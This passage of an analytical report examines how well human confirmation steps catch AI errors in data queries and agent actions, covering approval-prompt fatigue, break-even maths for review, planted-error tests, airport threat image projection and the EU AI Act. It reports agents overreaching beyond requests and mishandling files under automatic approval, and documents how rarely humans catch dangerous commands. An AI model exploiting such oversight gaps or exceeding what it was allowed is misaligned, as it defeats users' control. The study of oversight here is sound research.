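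Frequent checks save time when the agent often makes mistakes or takes a long time to redo its work. In an example with five steps, the agent gets each of the first two right 70% of the time and each of the last two 85% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated schedule and a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the schedule and 265 with the single check, a 13.5% reduction, and 81% of participants preferred the schedule. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

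#### Early checks for data queries

For a data query, the most useful early check is whether the dataset is the right one. If the dataset is wrong, the user's answers about price basis and frequency may be wasted, because another dataset may have different options. ondata's instructions already put the choice of dataset before the filters.

A user may not notice a mistake once a plausible figure appears, which is a better reason to ask before retrieval than the time saved by avoiding repeated work. In the experiment, 78% of the time went on the agent's own work, and redoing a step took 10 or 20 seconds, but a simple database query usually runs quickly, so repeating it takes little time.

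Zhou and colleagues' model doesn't cover that risk, because it assumes that users recognise errors when they check. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, although in three of those they could tell something was wrong. Six of the seven trials in the main experiment contained an error, so participants had more reason to pay attention than most people who query a database.

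### How people respond to repeated prompts

Some of the largest datasets on approval prompts come from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

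Anthropic also tested whether people would reject a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with the command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A catch rate of 13.6% for an obvious danger is very low, even allowing for the study's limits. The figures may be lower than in ordinary work because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, since it published the results to support its decision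 to replace most prompts with an automated check.

Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, 13 times the rate for commands. This suggests that they are willing to object when a prompt concerns what they want done. The gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans, because a plan is also more likely to need changes. A confirmation screen for a data query concerns what the user wants, so it is closer to a plan than to a command, as long as it appears once per question and not once per technical step.

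Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. The study collected only incidents, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

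As people gain experience with an agent, they may supervise it differently without becoming indifferent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some had presumably learned when to check its work. But interrupting helps only if the user notices something unusual, and a line like "Prices: current" usually doesn't seem unusual.

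#### Saved preferences and standing rules

A query tool could ask less often by remembering earlier answers. AmbiSQL stores the user's clarifications and replaces any that conflict with a later answer. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. If a tool based its defaults on approvals, a user who had clicked past "Prices: current" ten times could make a mistake the default. An explicit answer about whether to adjust prices for inflation is better evidence of what the user wants.

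Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

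The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than those asked to approve every action (a difference of 20.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

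People with fewer prompts were no more careful with those that remained, which is evidence against a simple theory of fatigue. The groups differed in several ways, so we can't tell why from this study. A rule such as "always use constant prices" might work better than these permission rules because it would settle the matter without another prompt, but the user would have to know enough to set it.

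### When review lowers the error rate

A review can also make results worse, because reviewers sometimes change a correct query into a wrong one. Let p be the share of queries that are wrong before review, c the catch rate, r the share of caught errors that the reviewer repairs correctly, and f the share of correct queries that the reviewer makes wrong. Usually f is smaller than the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can reject a correct query and still end up with the right figure.

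Of the wrong queries, a share cr become correct, so p(1 − cr) remain wrong. Of the correct queries, (1 − p)f become wrong. The error rate after review is therefore

p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)f

For illustration, suppose reviewers catch half the errors, repair 80% of those and spoil 2% of the correct queries. These are not measured rates.

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 19.4% |
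| 10% | 7.8% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 3.2% |

Review lowers the error rate only if p is above the break-even point:

p* = f / (cr + f)

With these inputs, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. The first row of the table is close to the performance of GPT 6 Sol on Dutch official statistics, where it selected exactly the right data for 70% of English questions even with the correct tables supplied. At an error rate of about 30%, a reviewer would have to be quite bad to do harm. For a simple request, such as last year's German unemployment rate, the error rate may well be below the break-even point.

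The catch rate c may change as the model improves. If errors become rarer and c falls to 25%, the break-even point rises to 9.1%. Inattentive reviewers will probably also spoil fewer correct queries. Someone who approves everything unread has c = 0 and f = 0, so the review only adds a click and leaves the error rate unchanged.

#### Rates from a recent experiment

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured rough counterparts of c and f in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to let an AI agent take an action, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half the actions broke the user's instructions to the agent.

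| | Plain prompt | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions rejected | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Legitimate actions rejected | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |

The organised version repeated the user's instructions and explained how the agent's earlier steps had led to the proposed action. Most of the improvement came from the information itself. People who saw a plain log of the same facts in chronological order rejected 67.5% of unsafe actions, and the further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance.

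If reviewers repaired 80% of the errors they caught, and every legitimate action they rejected counted as an error, review would break even when 19% of actions were wrong, with either version. Reviewers caught far more errors with the fuller display, but at that error rate the extra false alarms would cancel out the advantage. With half the actions wrong, as in the experiment, the error rate after review would be 27% with the fuller display and 36% with the plain prompt.

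Counting every rejection as spoiled is harsh, because a user who rejects a correct query can reconsider and run it. Participants also saw far more bad actions than they would in normal use, which probably made them more likely to reject actions in general. A designer would need rates from the tool's own users before relying on such a calculation.

#### The user's time and the cost of a wrong figure

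The benefit also has to be worth the time. Let L be the cost of a wrong figure in minutes of work, and t the average time spent on review and repairs. The review is worthwhile if

L × [pcr − (1 − p)f] > t

In the illustrative example with 10% of queries wrong, review prevents a net 2.2 wrong figures per 100 queries. If each wrong figure wastes 30 minutes, review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 40 seconds per query. If a wrong figure ends up in a published report and takes ten hours to correct, even 13 minutes of review per query would be justified.

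When the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the expression in brackets is negative because the review adds more errors than it removes. The more harm each error does, the less attractive the review becomes. The designer would have to improve the review first, for example by making it harder to change a correct setting by accident.

A system can also limit review to the queries most likely to be wrong. Suppose a quarter of the queries have an error rate of 34% and the rest 2%, for an average of 10%. With the same illustrative reviewer, checking every query lowers the overall error rate to 7.8%. Checking only the risky quarter lowers it to 6.9%, with a quarter of the interruptions, because reviewers no longer introduce errors into the safer queries.

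This depends on finding the risky queries. If the system picked a quarter of all queries for confirmation at random, the error rate would fall only to about 9.5%. The ARCS results suggest that a model's own judgement is a weak guide, since even GPT 6 Sol missed some of the ambiguity in most tasks. A model that is confidently wrong also won't flag its query.

A fixed rule could catch some of those cases by having the system ask whenever the user's question leaves out a dimension whose permitted values give noticeably different answers. For German manufacturing, the system would then ask about inflation even if the model assigned high confidence to using current prices. The rule would not detect that "output" was the wrong indicator, because the user did specify an indicator.

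## Measuring how many errors the check catches

A designer can measure how many errors users catch by mixing deliberately wrong queries with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones users reject or fix. The same test also gives the false-alarm and repair rates, which the designer needs to work out whether review lowers the error rate.

### Setting up the test

The procedure has six steps:

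1. Draw a random sample of real questions from the tool's records. Keep the users' own wording, however vague.
2. Have an expert fix the correct parameters for each question, if possible after asking the person who typed it what they wanted.
3. Run the model on the same questions and compare its queries with the expert's. Its mistakes show how often each dimension goes wrong and supply realistic errors to plant.
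4. Prepare a correct and a wrong version of each query, and decide at random which version each reviewer sees. Keep the share of wrong queries close to the model's real error rate.
5. Ask ordinary users to review the queries on the normal screen, without mentioning planted errors.
6. Record the catches, false alarms, repairs and time for each reviewer.

The expert's answers determine what counts as an error, but some questions are ambiguous. If one expert takes "output" to mean gross output and another takes it to mean gross value added, a reviewer who approves a query based on either meaning has arguably made no mistake. Such a question belongs in the test only if the person who asked it can say which meaning they intended.

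The third step uses the model's own errors because errors that a designer makes up tend to be too easy to catch. The automated checker for text-to-SQL withheld answers with planted errors far more often than it withheld the model's own wrong answers, and human reviewers may show a similar gap.

The planted errors should include missing filters as well as wrong ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many various AI systems found. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Human reviewers may catch omissions more reliably, but a test must include some to measure this.

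Reviewers who didn't ask the question themselves also need to know what the user wanted. It is better to give them the user's purpose, such as "You are writing an article about whether German factories make more than they did in 2015", than to tell them to "use constant prices". The reviewer then has to realise that price rises matter, as the real user would. Telling them to use constant prices would make the error far too easy to catch, like the slate in the voting experiments.

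The software should count a catch only if the reviewer objects to the parameter that is wrong. A reviewer who changes the end year but leaves "Prices: current" in place has not caught the price error. To count as a repair, the final query must also be correct.

### Why the errors should be rare and unannounced

The test needs many reviews when errors are rare. To match a model that gets 10% of queries wrong, a test with 50 planted errors needs 500 reviews, such as 25 from each of 20 people. Making half the queries wrong would cut that to 100 reviews, but it would probably inflate the catch rate, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Reviewers who find mistakes in half the queries will also guess what the test is about.

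Warning participants that there are errors to find has much the same effect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after learning that some were hidden, although practice may explain part of the increase. Participants must still consent to the test, but the researcher can describe it as a study of how people use the tool and explain the planted errors afterwards.

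### What 30 catches out of 50 show

If the 20 reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors and reject nine of the 450 correct queries, the catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 2%.

With only 50 errors, the catch rate is quite uncertain. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is the Wilson formula, in which c is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors and k is 1.96:

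[c + k²/2n ± k √(c(1 − c)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

With c = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If a redesigned screen scored 70% in a test of the same size, the designer couldn't be confident it was better. With 120 catches out of 200, the interval would narrow to 53–67%.

The formula treats the 50 results as independent, but one careless reviewer can miss several errors. If each person sees m errors and results from the same person have a correlation of ρ, n results give only as much information as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten people, five errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the 50 errors count as about 28, and the interval widens to 42–76%. Recruiting more people is therefore better than giving each person more queries.

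#### Telling good judgement from suspicion

A high catch rate doesn't always reflect good judgement, because someone who rejects every query catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The reviewers in the example therefore score

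d' = 0.25 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.3

A score of zero means that people reject correct queries as often as wrong ones.

Reviewers who catch 80% of errors but also reject 7% of correct queries also score about 2.3. They are more willing to reject a query, but no better at telling wrong queries from correct ones. In 1,000 queries of which 100 are wrong, they would catch 20 more errors than the first group and reject 45 more correct queries.

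This helps a designer tell whether a new screen improves judgement or only makes people warier. The rates that Hossain and colleagues published for decisions about AI agents give a d' of about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the organised evidence. The organised evidence therefore seems to have helped people tell unsafe actions from legitimate ones, even though it also increased false alarms.

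The measure assumes that right and wrong queries produce equally variable impressions on the reviewer. It also has no finite value if nobody raises a false alarm, so analysts usually add half a case to the counts. Errors that the screen doesn't show need a separate calculation. Reviewers can reject queries with these errors only by luck, so a pooled score would make their judgement look worse than it is.

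### Splitting the results

Reviewers can catch 60% of errors overall but catch them much more often in some parameters than in others. The next table shows invented results for the 50 planted errors, ten per row. The last column shows how the model's own errors might be distributed.

| Wrong parameter | Where the value came from | Caught | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Typed by the user | 9 of 10 | 5% |
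| Start year | Typed by the user | 9 of 10 | 5% |
| Indicator | Interpreted by the model | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Price basis | Added by the model | 4 of 10 | 30% |
| Seasonal adjustment | Added by the model | 2 of 10 | 30% |

The test contained as many country errors as price errors, but this model makes six times as many price errors. Weighting each row by the last column gives the catch rate for the errors users would actually face:

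0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 45%

The designer can recalculate this figure when a new model changes the mix of errors. But if the error rate changes a lot, people could check more or less carefully, so the designer would need to run a new test.

Splitting the catch rate by dimension shows which line of the screen to improve. Splitting it by whether the user typed the value tests the idea that people mostly check their own words. The two splits can be combined, because one user may type "real growth" while another leaves the price basis to the model. If people catch price errors only when they have mentioned prices, a direct question may help more than a better label.

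Ten errors per row are enough to distinguish the highest catch rate from the lowest. The interval for country runs from 60% to 98%, and the one for seasonal adjustment from 6% to 51%. The intervals for indicator and price basis overlap heavily, so this test doesn't show that reviewers are better at catching indicator errors than price basis errors.

### Approval rates, confidence and satisfaction

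Most tools already record how often users approve a query, but this approval rate doesn't show how many errors they catch. In the example, users approved 461 of 500 queries, or 92%, and their catch rate was 60%. If they had rejected only five of the wrong queries and 34 of the correct ones, the approval rate would still have been 92%, but the catch rate would have been 10%. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped reading.

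Measuring confidence can't replace counting the errors caught either, since programmers were often highly confident about defects they had missed. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new interface made people more confident about the errors they missed without helping them catch more. A designer who had measured only confidence would have recorded that as an improvement. Satisfaction can stay the same while the query changes a great deal, as happened with the research coordinators in the study by Fang and colleagues.

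Review time is useful for calculating the cost of a review but not its quality. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One compares it with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. In a study that measured only time, the second analyst would score better despite leaving both errors in.

### How airports use planted errors

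Airports have planted test threats in routine work for years, using a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer should press a button on seeing the item, and the system then shows whether it was a test. If it was, the officer looks at the bag again without the added picture.

The largest analysis of this method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers about 1.2 million projected items and 728 screeners at one European airport. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Planted errors can therefore show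 who performs better, or whether performance is changing.

Projected images are less reliable as a measure of how many real threats screeners would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but the projected images also had faults that could give them away. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of such images, and the screeners judged that 34% had visible artefacts, showed an unrealistic situation, or both.

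Another weakness is that screeners may recognize test images they have seen before. The hit rate at the airport rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from seeing the same images again. They also couldn't calculate d' because they had no usable false-alarm rate. The system didn't separate mistaken alarms from alarms for bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

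Assessing one person also takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 93 planted items per person in the first six months and 189 in the last six, because by then most screeners were doing so well that their scores hardly differed. An older study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommends pooling the data and using a large, representative collection of items.

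Few users of a query tool would see enough planted errors to be assessed individually this way. Someone who asks ten questions a week, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take more than six years to see 100 planted errors. Results pooled across users can still show how well a screen works.

#### Planting errors in live queries

A query tool could copy the airport method by changing one parameter in a user's real query. After the user clicked "approve", the tool would reveal the change and restore the original query before fetching any data. The main advantage is that the user cares about the answer.

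Only the first planted error would surprise users, so they would probably catch later ones at a higher rate. Planted errors could also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. A user could likewise approve the restored query without reading it, although the model's original choice may also be wrong. If the software failed to restore the query, the test would put a wrong figure in someone's work.

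Regulators in other fields accept planted tests despite such problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. The paper proposes a similar test for companies that develop advanced AI, to measure the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the companies' human reviewers, and they expect such tests to overstate performance because people who suspect a test behave differently.

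### Judging a claim that results are "human validated"

"Human validated" can mean that an expert compared every figure with its source, or that a user clicked "approve" on a list of four parameters. Anyone assessing the claim should first ask who did the reviewing, what they saw and what they could have noticed. The supplier should then be able to produce these records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
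|---|---|
| The user's question and any later clarifications | Judging what the user wanted |
| The model's first query, with the model version | Counting the errors present before review |
| The screen as the user saw it | Checking whether an error was visible |
| Each change, rejection or approval, with its time | Counting catches and false alarms |
| The query that finally ran, with the version of the data | Counting repairs and newly introduced errors |
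| Errors found later, with their severity | Finding out what reviewers missed |

Ipeirotis and Zheng couldn't calculate a catch rate for their SQL users because the tool hadn't kept the model's first query, which is easy to overlook. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes records for companies that use AI in their own research, suggests it is also useful to record how much AI helped with the review and whether someone found each defect during the review or only later. If another model highlighted the mistakes for the reviewer, the results don't show what people would catch without it.

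An outside expert can use these records to estimate a catch rate from ordinary use. Suppose users changed or rejected 100 of 1,000 queries, and the expert finds that 60 of them were wrong. The expert then checks a random 300 of the 900 approved queries and finds 15 errors, which suggests 45 among all 900. Users therefore caught about 60 of 105 errors, or 57%. The expert may need to ask users what they meant, because a query for gross output looks correct to anyone who assumes "output" means gross output.

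A small audit that finds no errors proves little. By the formula Lijo uses, if none of k randomly chosen results is wrong, the error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95% confidence. That is 14% after 20 clean results and 3% after 100.

The strongest evidence would come from randomly assigning users to work with or without the confirmation step and comparing the final error rates. Lijo recommends that the auditor not know which group a result came from. This comparison counts every effect of the review, including correct queries that users make wrong, but it needs a lot of data. Each group would need roughly 2,600 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7.8%, the result in the earlier illustration. A test with planted errors needs much less data and is good evidence if it used ordinary users, realistic errors and enough correct queries to measure false alarms.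 The number of approved queries, the model's benchmark score and a satisfaction survey do not show that the human check works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. It does not specify what share of errors those people must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness is enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the article from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed uses cover eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, so an assistant that only looks up published statistics is unlikely to be covered,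 though it could be if its provider offered it for one of those uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would also cover some broadly marketed systems whose providers fail to exclude such uses. Adding a confirmation step would not be enough to avoid the high-risk category, because the draft, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), rules out an exemption based simply on requiring human involvement.
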